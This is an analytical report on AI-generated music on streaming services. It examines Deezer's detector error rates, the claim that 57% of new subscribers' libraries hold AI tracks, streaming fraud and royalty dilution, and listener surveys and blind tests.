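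To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an outside tester would have to run about 30,000 human-made tracks through the detector without a single wrong flag. The Free Music Archive test used about 5,000 human-made tracks, so its 0.13% rate amounts to six or seven mistakes.

Independent tests of commercial detectors give some reason for caution about figures that companies publish themselves. On a smaller sample, Liu and colleagues found that the detector from the French company Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 9.0% of human-made tracks, and that one from Resemble AI, which mainly detects fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8%. They did not test Deezer's working detector.

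The 57% figure puts a rough upper limit on Deezer's false positive rate. If every library held 500 human-made tracks and no AI-generated ones, a false positive rate of 0.17% would be enough to flag at least one track in 57% of the libraries. For libraries of this size, a higher rate would have pushed the count above 57%. The same reasoning applied to the 43% that Deezer reported in June gives a limit of 0.11%. Deezer's working detector therefore seems to perform much better than the published method did in the independent benchmark, though this does not show that its false positive rate is as low as 0.01%.

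Dugelay and colleagues call false positives, where a detector flags human-made music as AI-generated, an "asymmetric threat" because they may permanently damage an artist's income and reputation. They recommend that a person review the detector's result before a service acts on it. According to *Detect AI music*, Deezer processes more than 150,000 deliveries a day. Even if all of them were human-made, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce only about 15 wrong flags a day, few enough for people to review.

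### How errors change the 57%

One wrongly flagged track makes a whole library count as containing AI-generated music. The "at least one" formula from the previous section gives the chance of this, with the false positive rate in place of the share of AI-generated tracks. For a library of 500 human-made tracks and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%.

Some of these libraries also contain real AI-generated tracks and would count anyway. Let *F* be the chance of at least one false positive in a library, and *t* the share of libraries with at least one AI-generated track that the detector correctly recognises. Deezer's count then equals *t* + (1 − *t*)*F*. Setting this to 0.57 gives

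*t* = (0.57 − *F*)/(1 − *F*)

The last column of the table shows the result.

| False positive rate | Libraries of 500 human-made tracks with at least one wrong flag | Libraries with a correctly recognised AI-generated track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 54.8% |
| 0.02% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.03% | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 29.1% |

If Deezer's stated maximum false-positive rate is correct, false positives add at most about two percentage points to the 57%, and the figure without them is still above half. At a rate of 0.03%, the best result in Deezer's own papers, that figure would be about half. At 0.1%, fewer than a third of the new subscribers would have an AI-generated track that the detector had correctly recognised. The 57% therefore depends heavily on an error rate that Deezer has published without the supporting test.

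The calculation assumes that wrong flags occur at random and separately in each library, but all libraries share the labels in Deezer's catalogue. If the detector wrongly flagged one hit that a tenth of new subscribers had saved, all of them would be counted as having AI-generated music. A famous artist would probably notice the label and complain, though, so the remaining errors are more likely to affect obscure recordings that few people save.

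Old songs may also reduce the number of wrong flags. No recording from 1975 can be fully AI-generated, so Deezer could use release dates to avoid flagging old recordings, though it has not said whether it does. If Deezer mainly scans new deliveries, and only 100 of the 500 tracks in a library are recent enough to have been checked, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce a wrong flag in 1.0% of libraries instead of 4.9%.

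Missed tracks, by contrast, lower the figure. Correcting for the 0.2% miss rate that Deezer gives would raise the share of libraries with an AI-generated track only from 57.0% to 57.1% in the simple model from the previous section. The real miss rate could be much higher if people save altered songs or songs from generators that Deezer does not cover. For illustration, if the detector missed one in five of the AI-generated tracks people save and had no false positives, the true share of libraries would be about 65%.

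False positives and missed AI-generated tracks can also cancel out. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and 500 tracks per library, the detector would only have to miss about 6% of AI-generated tracks for the 57% figure to be correct.

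## How AI-generated music reaches services, listeners and the royalty pool

Few distributors stop AI-generated songs from reaching streaming services. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago, tested this in November and December 2025 for *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*. They made songs with Suno, Udio and two open-source generators, invented artist names, generated cover art, and submitted eight songs to each of 11 distributors. Five of the distributors had policies against distributing AI-generated music.

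Nine distributors accepted all eight songs, including four of the five that had policies against AI-generated music. RouteNote rejected all eight and Horus Music rejected seven, but both cited general requirements, and neither identified a song as AI-generated. Only Amuse and Landr did. Together they identified ten of their 16 songs, but approved them because they allow AI-generated music. CD Baby and OffStep, which did not allow it at the time, accepted all 16 of their songs, although both say that a person reviews every submission.

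The streaming services rejected very few of the songs. Spotify and Tidal accepted all 73 that the distributors had approved, and Apple Music rejected two. Six songs never reached Deezer because Landr wrongly believed that Deezer refuses AI-generated music. The researchers uploaded at most two songs a day to each distributor, so the test covers only small batches, and a distributor might notice someone who sends hundreds at once.

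Wu and colleagues calculate that a $100 annual subscription to a music generator yields about 6,000 songs, and that a distributor will deliver them all for $26 or less, which brings the total to about two cents a song. They also estimate that a song with 6,000 plays a month earns about $200 a year on Spotify, or 0.28 cents a play. At that rate, one song with about 45,000 plays in a year would cover the cost of all 6,000. The same plays spread evenly over the 6,000 songs would earn nothing, because Spotify pays no royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in 12 months. Uploaders without a loyal audience therefore have a reason to release as many songs as they can and hope that one succeeds.

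Wu and colleagues found about 371,000 artist names on Spotify with at least one fully AI-generated track, and 72% of these had released nothing else. Most released music at a fairly ordinary pace, but 2.7% released more than 30 tracks a month, and by October 2025 these were putting out more AI-generated music than all the others together. One name had more than 60,000 tracks. One person can upload under many names, so even fewer people may be responsible.

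### Daily deliveries since January 2025

Deezer's own counts show how quickly the supply of AI-generated music has grown. The table's last column gives the rest of each day's deliveries, which includes human-made and AI-assisted tracks and any AI-generated tracks the detector missed.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
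| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 or fewer |

The November total comes from Music In Africa, which reported that Deezer was receiving about 147,000 new tracks a day, up from 107,000 in September. The other totals are calculated from Deezer's counts and percentages. Deliveries of non-AI music have stayed level or fallen slightly since November 2025, so AI-generated tracks account for all of the growth.

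AI-generated tracks may have made up slightly under half of deliveries to Deezer on an average day in June. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives a daily average of 90,000 such tracks for that month, but according to its notes, their share passed 50% "on peak days".

Deezer's list of known AI-generated tracks grew from 13.4 million to more than 42 million by mid-October, an average of about 99,000 a day for 2026. That is well above the daily counts for April and June, so deliveries must have risen sharply after June unless Deezer identified several million older tracks late.

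Other services have seen similar growth. Tidal found that almost half the music it received over three months was fully AI-generated (Hawkins, *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music*, 2026). Tencent Music, which runs several of China's largest streaming services, described "explosive growth" in AI-generated songs (Caixin, *AI Music Boom Tests Tencent Music's Business Model*, 2026).

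Wu and colleagues estimated how much of Spotify's music is AI-generated. They used a published list of nearly all the tracks in its catalogue and checked whether Deezer had labelled those released since January 2024 as AI-generated. They found 77% of these tracks on Deezer. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer is not available. In January 2024, less than 1% of each week's new tracks were AI-generated. In the week of 3 November 2025, there were 202,046 new AI-generated tracks, 238,646 human-made ones and 60,022 that the researchers could not classify, so at least 40% were AI-generated. AI-generated tracks made up 5.1% of the whole catalogue, which includes decades of older music.

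That weekly count equals about 29,000 tracks a day, compared with the 50,000 a day that Deezer reported in the same month. Spotify deletes tracks it considers spam (75 million by its own account in 2025), and the researchers could not count those it had already removed.

### How much people listen

AI-generated music makes up a far smaller share of listening than of deliveries. It accounted for about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in late 2025 and between 1% and 3% in 2026. Deezer classified most of these streams as fraudulent. It put the share at up to 70% in autumn 2025 and later at up to 85% for the whole of 2025.

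Deezer's figures imply that genuine listening to AI-generated music held steady or grew as a share of total streams. If 0.5% of streams are AI-generated and 70% of those are fraudulent, genuine plays make up about 0.15% of streams once the fraudulent ones are removed. With the 2026 figures and 85% fraud, the share is between 0.15% and 0.46%. Both fraud rates are maximums ("up to"), so the real shares could be higher. These figures do not support the claim in The Verge Today's *Ai music is flooding streaming services but who wants it* that the higher fraud rate was a sign that people were seeking out AI-generated music less often.

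Figures for other services are similar. Barmack (2026) reported in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that AI-generated tracks make up a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. In November 2026, the trade site Digital Music News compared disclosures from Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify and found that consumption of AI-generated music was largely similar at all four. Wu and colleagues estimated from play counts that AI-generated tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in each month from January to May 2026.

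The Spotify estimate could be too low or too high. The researchers followed a fixed set of songs, so they largely missed songs released in 2026, when deliveries were highest. They also left out plays of tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays because Spotify does not publish those counts. But their total includes any bot plays that Spotify did not catch.

Deezer attributes its low share of AI listening to its policy of not recommending AI-generated tracks. This can only be part of the reason, because AI-generated music had a similarly small share on Spotify, which had no such policy at the time of the study. Most AI-generated songs find only a small audience. In the first five months of 2026, 92.7% of the AI-generated tracks in the Spotify study had fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 67.5% of human-made tracks. Only 0.1% had at least 100,000 plays, compared with 1% of human-made tracks.

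AI-generated songs do better in the middle range of popularity than these figures suggest. Wu and colleagues call an AI-generated track a hit if it has at least 6,000 plays a month, a low threshold compared with the charts. In the latest month they examined, 2,450 AI artists released 8,475 such tracks. Human artists released an average of about 72,000 a month in late 2025, so roughly one in ten new songs at this level is AI-generated. A song with 6,000 plays a month hardly affects a service's total plays, but several thousand new ones each month give listeners many chances to save one.

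All of these shares leave out AI-generated music that nobody has identified. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, writes that a report leaked from a major record label describes AI-generated tracks with millions of plays but no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, names two well-known AI artists, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, whose music had no AI label on those services, Deezer or Tidal.

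If the labels are missing on Deezer because its detector missed songs by these artists, Deezer's figure for AI music's share of streams is too low, and a new subscriber whose only AI-generated track was by Sienna Rose would not count towards the 57%. The Spotify study uses Deezer's labels, so it would have the same gap. If the detector recognised the songs but Deezer failed to show the labels, Deezer's internal figures would be unaffected.

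### Routes into a playlist

The library imports behind Deezer's figure show which songs new subscribers had saved, but not whether they found them through a recommendation, a friend or a search. Evidence on how listeners find AI-generated songs has to come from other sources, and it is uneven.

Recommendations are the best-documented route to listeners. Wu and colleagues collected 3.5 billion links between 33.5 million Spotify tracks, where a link from one track to another means Spotify recommends the second to people who have played the first. AI-generated tracks made up 1.2% of the tracks in this network, compared with 5.1% of the catalogue. Most human-made tracks (84%) had no link to an AI-generated one. But 93% of AI-generated tracks linked to others, and on average nearly 40% of an AI-generated track's links led to more AI-generated music.

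Someone who plays only human-made music will therefore get few AI-generated recommendations, but may still get some. If a person plays 20 human-made songs picked at random from the network, there is a 97% chance that at least one links to an AI-generated track. But each track has about 100 links, so Spotify may never show that particular one. Once the person plays an AI-generated song, Spotify is likely to recommend many more, which would lead to the clustering described earlier.

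The network shows what Spotify can recommend, but not whether people accept or save it. In January 2026, TechRadar quoted Spotify subscribers who complained that they no longer trust Discover Weekly, a playlist of recommendations the service generates for each user every Monday.

Mood playlists, such as those for sleeping or studying, are another plausible route. Since people may save them without looking at the songs, whoever runs one can add AI-generated tracks without putting listeners off. Ormella, an artist quoted by TIME (2026), complained that AI songs were replacing songs by real artists on popular playlists, but her complaint does not show how common this is. It would be useful to measure the share of AI-generated tracks on the most-followed sleep and study playlists, and how many people have saved those playlists.

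Some listeners save an AI-generated song because they think the artist is a person. The best-known case is the Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and had more than a million monthly listeners within weeks. Its creators distributed AI-generated photographs of the imaginary musicians (Fortune, 2026). News coverage of the deception probably brought in many of these listeners, including some who were curious and knew the music was AI-generated.

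Some uploaders impersonate real artists by delivering generated songs under their names. The service may then place such a song on the artist's existing page, where fans find it among the genuine recordings. NerdWallet's *Is Your Favorite New Artist Actually an AI Robot?* describes a fake song attributed to Blaze Foley, a country songwriter who died in 1989. The distributor SoundOn had delivered it to Spotify. Spotify said it flagged the song to SoundOn and that the song soon came down. The case shows that impersonation can get a song onto a service, but not how many people saved this one before it came down.

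Other people knowingly choose AI-generated music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) mentions two AI acts, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, that reached Billboard charts in the United States. In the November 2026 Ipsos survey, 61% of music streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five percentage points from a year earlier.

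Listeners who like an AI-generated song seem less likely to look for more by the same artist than listeners who like a human-made one. Wu and colleagues looked at artists who had a song in the top 1% of either AI-generated or human-made songs, and compared the songs they released before and after it. The median number of plays per day was 16 times higher for the later songs among human artists, and five times higher among AI artists. Listeners who don't look for more would have one or two AI-generated tracks in their library instead of a whole collection.

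### How streaming fraud works

A person who wants to collect royalties without real listeners generates songs and uploads them through a distributor under many artist names. They then set up listener accounts, or pay someone who already has them, and use software to play the songs around the clock. The service counts the plays and pays the distributor a share of the royalty pool, and the distributor pays the uploader.

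Streaming songs nonstop from many accounts can be profitable. As a rough example, an account that plays 2.5-minute songs without a break gets through 576 a day, so 1,000 accounts produce 576,000 plays. At 0.28 cents each, those plays earn about $1,600 a day, or $584,000 a year. If every account needs a $12 monthly subscription, the subscriptions cost $144,000 a year.

Music generators help the uploader avoid attention by supplying enough songs to spread the plays across. The service would probably notice if all 576,000 daily plays went to one song by an unknown artist. If they are spread over 10,000 songs, each gets about 58 a day, which looks like an ordinary musician's modest success. Before music generators, someone running such a scheme had to record, buy or steal the 10,000 songs.

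US prosecutors have secured a guilty plea in one case of streaming fraud involving AI-generated songs. In September 2024 they charged a North Carolina man over a scheme that Forbes valued at $10 million, and he pleaded guilty to fraud in March 2026. According to TIME, he generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used bots to play them billions of times. At 0.28 cents a play, earning $10 million would take about 3.6 billion plays, which is consistent with TIME's account. Over 300,000 songs, that would average about 12,000 plays each.

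Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are of music that isn't AI-generated. Streams of AI-generated tracks are much more likely to be fraudulent, but there are far fewer of them. Deezer reported that 8% of all streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI-generated tracks made up 0.5% of streams, as they did late that year, and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, they accounted for about 5% of the fraud. Even at 3% of streams, the highest share Deezer has reported, they would account for only about a third.

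Deezer goes beyond its figures when it concludes that the primary purpose of uploading AI-generated tracks is evidently fraud. The 85% is a share of streams, and most uploaded tracks have hardly any streams. A small number of tracks played heavily by bots could produce nearly all of the fraudulent plays, even if most uploaders were only hoping for listeners. To show that fraud is the main purpose, Deezer would need to publish the share of AI-generated tracks, or of their uploaders, that it has linked to manipulation.

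The estimate also depends on how well Deezer recognises bots, and the company has not published a test of this. The 85% would be too low if bots that closely imitate human listening were counted as genuine listeners, and too high if real people were mistaken for bots, as might happen to someone who plays the same sleep music all night.

### What AI-generated tracks take from the pool

Removing fraudulent streams greatly reduces the royalties that AI-generated tracks receive. Suppose a service divides €1,000,000 equally among 100 million streams, and AI-generated tracks account for 2% of them. If the service counts every stream, including fraudulent ones, each earns one cent and the AI-generated tracks receive €20,000.

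Now suppose the service finds that 85% of the 2 million AI streams are fraudulent and excludes them. That removes 1.7 million streams and leaves 300,000. The total falls to 98.3 million, so the AI-generated tracks receive

€1,000,000 × 300,000 / 98,300,000 ≈ €3,050

The remaining €16,950 goes to everyone else, because the service divides the same pool over fewer streams. Each stream now earns about 1.02 cents.

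If AI-generated tracks have a share *a* of all streams, and a share *q* of those streams is fraudulent, the tracks receive *a*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *aq*) of the royalty pool once the fraudulent streams are excluded. The table applies this formula to the range of *a* that Deezer gives for its own service, with *q* at 85%. The last column shows the tracks' share if the service catches only half of the fraudulent streams.

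| AI share of streams | All streams count | All fraudulent streams removed | Half of the fraudulent streams removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10,000 | €1,513 | €5,775 |
| 2% | €20,000 | €3,052 | €11,599 |
| 3% | €30,000 | €4,618 | €17,473 |

A service that misses half of the fraud pays AI-generated tracks almost four times as much as one that catches all of it. The example still counts fraudulent streams of other tracks in the total. If the service also removed those, using Deezer's overall fraud rate of 8%, 92 million streams would remain and the AI-generated tracks would receive about €3,260.

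The loss on Deezer is therefore small for human musicians as a group. In the 2% example, other rights holders receive 99.7% of the pool. Deezer likewise told the Boston broadcaster GBH (2025) that the dilution of royalties was less than 1%. The loss may not be evenly spread, though. A composer of piano music for sleep playlists competes with AI-generated tracks much more directly than a famous singer does, and could lose a large part of their income even if the total paid to human musicians hardly changes.

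Spotify, Apple Music and several other services also divide their royalties by share of streams, as Michigan Public explains. Wu and colleagues estimate that AI-generated tracks earned about $13.4 million on Spotify from January to May 2026. About 7% of the tracks had enough plays to earn anything, and 76.5% of those earned less than $10 over the five months. Only 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000.

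### The CISAC forecast

Deezer often cites its own figures alongside a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The study, in which Deezer took part, found that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, are at risk by 2028. *The Canary in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 policy paper from Duke University, gives similar figures for music: 24% of creators' revenues at risk, an annual loss of €4 billion, and €16 billion a year for AI-generated music by 2028.

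A loss of €4 billion, or 24%, implies that music creators would otherwise earn about €16.7 billion in 2028. For them to lose that much, paying customers would have to replace a great deal of human-made music with AI-generated music within a few years. Growth in the number of songs would not be enough, because a track that nobody plays doesn't reduce other creators' income.

So far, the supply of AI-generated music has grown fast enough to fit such a forecast, but listening has not. AI-generated tracks earned $13.4 million on Spotify in five months, or about $32 million a year. Wu and colleagues put Spotify's share of the streaming market at 31%. If AI-generated tracks earned at the same rate on every other service, they would earn about $100 million a year worldwide, roughly a fortieth of the forecast loss. That total includes royalties for the owners of recordings, so the songwriters' loss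 would be smaller.

Growth could still close some of the gap, but AI music's share of royalties would have to double about every five months from spring 2026 to rise from 0.3% to 24% by the end of 2028. Its share of streams on Deezer at least doubled between November 2025 and April 2026, but most of those AI streams were fraudulent, and genuine listening may not have grown at all.

Streaming figures also leave out some of the losses that creators fear. A café, an advertising agency or a film producer that used to license human-made music can generate its own, and that loss would never appear in Spotify's play counts. The forecast currently looks much too high for streaming alone, but it may turn out to be more accurate in those other markets.

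### Why few streams can mean many libraries

The 57% figure is compatible with AI-generated music's low share of listening because it counts new subscribers who have AI-generated songs in their playlists, not how often they play them. If a new subscriber plays 1,000 songs a month and one is an AI-generated song in their playlist, only 0.1% of their plays are AI-generated, but they count fully towards the 57%.

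The earlier calculation showed that if every library holds 500 tracks and AI-generated tracks are scattered at random, 0.17% of saved tracks is enough to produce the 57%. If people play all their saved tracks equally often, AI-generated songs would also make up 0.17% of plays from these libraries, which is within the range of 0.15% to 0.46% for genuine listening on Deezer. The close match is partly luck, since 500 is an assumed library size and the October arrivals had been listening on other services. But it shows that the 57% does not require more listening to AI-generated songs than the services report.

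A relatively small number of AI-generated songs could account for the 57% figure. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told The Verge that once Deezer removes fraud, listening to AI-generated music is "very concentrated on a few viral tracks". If a hundred such songs were each saved by 0.84% of people, independently of the others, 57% of libraries would contain at least one. This would be true even if nobody listened to the millions of other AI-generated tracks that arrive each month.

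Saved songs also stay in a library after people stop playing them. A person who added a Velvet Sundown song in July 2025 and never played it again would still have counted in October 2026. As long as people delete few old songs, the share of libraries with at least one AI-generated track can keep rising even if listening stays flat.

People save AI-generated songs far less often than the songs' share of the catalogue would suggest. If listeners picked songs at random from Spotify's catalogue, where 5.1% of tracks are AI-generated, a library of 500 would contain about 25 of them. Deezer's finding that 57% of new subscribers had AI-generated songs in their playlists can be true even if the average is less than one such song per subscriber.

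## What listeners believe and what they can hear

A new subscriber with one AI-generated song among 500 saved tracks could easily be unaware of it. Deezer's evidence that many listeners are unaware comes from the Ipsos survey it published with the 57% figure.

### The 2026 survey

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It ran the first edition from 6 to 10 October 2025, with the same number of people in the same countries. Wendel described it as an online survey of adults aged 18 to 65, with quotas to make each sample resemble the national population. If Ipsos kept this method in 2026, the results leave out everyone over 65.

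Of the 6,672 respondents who used music streaming, 74% thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Random error in a sample of this size is about one percentage point either way. The wording of the answer is a bigger problem, because Wendel wrote in one place that these people "don't think" they have such music, and in another that they thought their playlists were free of it. The first description could include people who were unsure, and being unsure is not a mistake. When Ipsos asked about recommendations in 2025, 25% of streaming users were uncertain whether their service had ever recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 58% believed it never had.

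Among all 9,000 respondents, 32% said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music, down from 39% in 2025. Nobody can check these answers, because people may hear a generated song in a shop or an online video without knowing it. Ipsos played two AI-generated songs to every participant in the 2025 survey, so the 39% presumably meant that they had never listened to any before the survey.

Support for labels is high and steady. In 2026, 80% of respondents agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The figure was also 80% in 2025, when the question covered only fully AI-generated music. The share of streaming users who wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music was 73% in 2025 and 72% in 2026. However, agreeing that a label should exist takes no effort, and the survey did not measure how many people would look at one.

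Many people want labels even for uses of AI that they accept. In 2026, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. Since 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music, at least 25% of respondents held both views (80 + 45 − 100). In Germany, people most often wanted to know how the artist had used AI (48%), according to Schwarzkopp. A detector that only recognises fully AI-generated tracks cannot supply this information, so services would have to get it from artists and distributors.

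### Comparing 74% with 57%

Deezer put the 74% next to the 57% to show that listeners are mistaken about their own playlists, but Ipsos asked one group of people what they believed, and Deezer scanned the playlists of a different group, its new subscribers.

If both percentages applied to the same group, then out of every 100 people, 74 would think they had no AI-generated music and 57 would have some. Those numbers add up to 131, so at least 31 people would be wrong in thinking they had none, and as many as 57 could be.

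| Overlap between belief and possession | People who have AI-generated music but think they have none | Share of those who think they have none who are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 31% | 42% |
| Belief and possession unrelated | 42% | 57% |
| As large as possible | 57% | 77% |

The overlap could be larger or smaller than in the middle row. People who save long playlists without looking at the songs are more likely to have AI-generated tracks and less likely to know about them, which increases the overlap. Fans of openly artificial acts such as Xania Monet know they have AI-generated music, which reduces it. Neither Deezer's count nor the survey shows which group is larger.

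The minimum of 31% also assumes that the 57% holds for streaming users in general, but the share among them is probably lower. If a share *h* of streaming users have AI-generated music, the minimum is *h* + 74% − 100%, or *h* − 26%. In the earlier invented example, where 43.5% of all streaming users have at least one such track, the minimum would be 17.5%. If *h* were 26% or less, it would be possible that no one was wrong, although many people still could be.

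Respondents may also have understood "my playlists" more narrowly than Deezer did. Someone who follows a stranger's 200-track sleep playlist might not think of it as theirs. If Deezer counted it, that person could answer honestly about the playlists they made and still appear mistaken.

Deezer could measure the overlap directly by asking new subscribers, just before they import their music, whether they think it includes fully AI-generated tracks, then comparing each answer with the imported library. Even 2,000 replies would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken people to within about two percentage points. This would replace the range of 31% to 57% with a single figure, though only for people who move to Deezer.

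A wrong answer to this question is weak evidence that a person can't recognise AI-generated music. Someone with one AI-generated song among 500 may never have played it, and to answer correctly they would have to recognise it and then remember it when the pollster asked. To test whether people can recognise AI-generated music, researchers have to play it to them.

### The blind test that 97% failed

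The 2025 survey began with such a test. Participants listened to three tracks and said which, if any, were fully AI-generated. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were AI-generated, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer announced that 97% of participants could not tell the difference.

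Terrence O'Brien explained in The Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants failed unless they classified all three tracks correctly. Someone who recognised both AI-generated songs but thought Juicy Lucy was also AI counted as unable to tell the difference.

Someone guessing at random on all three tracks would fail this test 87.5% of the time, because only one of the eight possible combinations of answers is fully correct. The 97% failure rate should therefore be compared with 87.5%, and much of the shock comes from readers comparing it with 50%.

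The participants still did much worse than chance. If all 9,000 had guessed, about 1,125 would be expected to pass, with a standard deviation of about 31. Around 270 passed.

One possible explanation is that people expect music to be human-made. Suppose participants hear no difference at all between the tracks and call each one AI-generated with probability *q*. To pass, they must say "AI" for both generated songs and "human" for the other, which happens with probability

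*q* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

This gives the 12.5% above for *q* = 0.5 and 2.9%, close to the actual result, for *q* = 0.19. Participants who could hear no difference and suspected only about one track in five of being AI-generated would produce Deezer's figure. Suspecting so few tracks would also lead people to assume that their own playlists contain no AI-generated music.

The answer form may also explain the 97% figure. If it had a "don't know" option for each track and people chose among the three options at random, only 1 in 27, or 3.7%, would pass, and the other 96.3% would fail. Neither Wendel nor O'Brien mentions such an option.

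The 97% failure rate does not show how often people were right about a single track. The share of correct answers could be anywhere from 3%, if those who failed got every track wrong, to 68%, if they each got two of the three right. Deezer could settle this by publishing the results for each track.

O'Brien obtained the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person classified all three correctly, about what guessing would produce. Of the 30 individual answers, 13 (43%) were right, while guessing would average 15. Several listeners told him that they had wrongly called one song human because it was so terrible and so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap.

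Deezer tested how well people can recognise AI-generated music. Its 9,000 participants were a large enough sample, but they all heard the same three songs. Testing more people would not show whether the result also holds for rap, piano music or a different pair of generated rock songs. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) nevertheless reported that 97% of listeners cannot distinguish AI-generated songs from human-composed ones, as if the result applied to music in general.

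Wendel reported that 71% of participants were surprised by the result and 52% felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. Because the test came at the start of the survey, it may have influenced their later answers. People who have just learned that they mistook AI-generated music for a human band's may be more inclined to ask for labels. Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are therefore most reliable if the second survey also began with the test.

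### Listening studies by researchers

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) reports an academic experiment with a simpler design. Participants heard two songs, one human-made and one AI-generated, and tried to tell which was which. The human-made songs were by independent artists on the music website Jamendo and came from a collection that researchers commonly use. When the researchers paired the songs at random, participants did no better than guessing.

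This paired test provides stronger evidence than Deezer's that people struggle to recognise AI-generated music. Participants knew that exactly one song in each pair was AI-generated, so a general reluctance to suspect AI could not lower their scores. The result is also easier to interpret because guessing would give an average score of 50%.

| Test | What each person heard | Result from guessing | Actual result |
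|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer and Ipsos, 2025 | The same three rock tracks, two of them AI-generated | 12.5% classify all three correctly | 3% |
| O'Brien's repeat with ten people | The same three tracks | 50% of single answers correct | 43% |
| *Echoes of Humanity* | One human-made and one AI-generated song, paired at random | 50% of pairs correct | No better than guessing |

Pairing songs at random may make the task harder, because differences in style, such as between quiet folk and dance music, can distract listeners from any signs of AI. Two songs in the same style would make a fairer comparison. Using independent artists may also matter, since some home recordings have rough sound or heavily processed voices that listeners could mistake for signs of AI.

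*Echoes of Humanity* reports that listeners try to identify AI-generated songs by cues such as repetitive structure and synthetic-sounding vocals. These cues are unreliable because plenty of human pop is repetitive, and singers have used software to make their voices sound artificial for decades. Deezer's published detection method relies on inaudible traces instead, so it can detect AI-generated songs that most listeners can't identify.

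Another kind of listening study measures how much people like the music. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which listeners rate songs from a new generator against songs from older generators or human composers, often for overall quality and creativity, and sometimes for melody, harmony and rhythm. A generator can score well in such a study even if everyone knows that software made the songs, and listeners can mistake an AI-generated song for a human one even if they find it dull. The two kinds of study are easy to confuse because, as *Echoes of Humanity* notes, researchers commonly consider a new generator successful when listeners mistake its songs for human ones.

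Outside these tests, no one tells listeners that one of the next two songs is AI-generated, and they are often working or driving while the music plays. But they can look up the artist, which participants in a blind test cannot do. A band with no concerts, no interviews and 40 albums in a year is suspicious however convincing its music sounds. For listeners who want to avoid AI-generated music without relying on a label, checking the artist probably works better than listening harder.

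### How attitudes are changing

People are using AI more without trusting it more. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 49% of respondents used AI at least weekly, up 13 points in a year, but the share who named trust among their main feelings towards it fell from 19% to 17%. Curiosity remained the most common feeling, at 55%.

Concerns about AI's effect on creativity are growing slowly across the eight countries, though Lanternier said they were "clearly growing". The share of respondents who think AI could reduce creativity in music production rose from 64% to 67%, and the share who expect more low-quality, generic music on streaming services rose from 51% to 54%. The share who believe fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods barely changed, from 70% to 69%. Opposition to including AI-generated songs in the main charts grew more, from 52% to 60%.

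Much larger changes occurred in the United States.

| View among US respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to a loss of creativity in music | 65% | 69% |
| AI will play a significant role in music creation | 62% | 51% |
| AI is a valuable tool to help musicians create | 54% | 37% |

If Ipsos questioned about 1,000 Americans each year, as it did Germans in 2026, a change of roughly four points could be due to chance. The falls of 11 and 17 points are much larger. They bring Americans close to the average of all respondents, which in 2026 was 50% for a significant role and 35% for a valuable tool. A year earlier, Americans had been 11 points above the average in expecting AI to play a significant role, so they have mostly lost an unusual enthusiasm rather than become unusually hostile. Deezer also treats the lower expectation as a more negative attitude, although a person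 can welcome AI in music and still doubt that it will matter much.

Brazilians remain much more positive than people in the other countries. In Brazil, 61% called AI a valuable tool for making music, and 63% believed they had listened to fully AI-generated music at least once, up from 46% in 2025. People in Japan reported the least exposure, with 46% saying they had never listened to such music, compared with 32% across all eight countries.

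The German results suggest that people don't come to like AI-generated music more as they hear more of it. Half of the German respondents thought they had heard fully AI-generated music, up from 36%, while the share who expected it to become popular fell from 46% to 33%. These surveys also measure only reported exposure, so a Japanese listener may have heard as many generated songs as a Brazilian one and noticed fewer of them.

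Demand for labels was strongest in France, where most of Deezer's direct subscribers live. 88% of people there wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 90% wanted them on AI-assisted music. The French were also the most likely to worry about a loss of creativity, at 76%, up six points. Deezer's policy of labelling AI-generated music therefore suits its home market particularly well.

A separate survey by Luminate, an entertainment analytics company, found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, Michigan Public reported. Net interest is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. About a third of people were indifferent.

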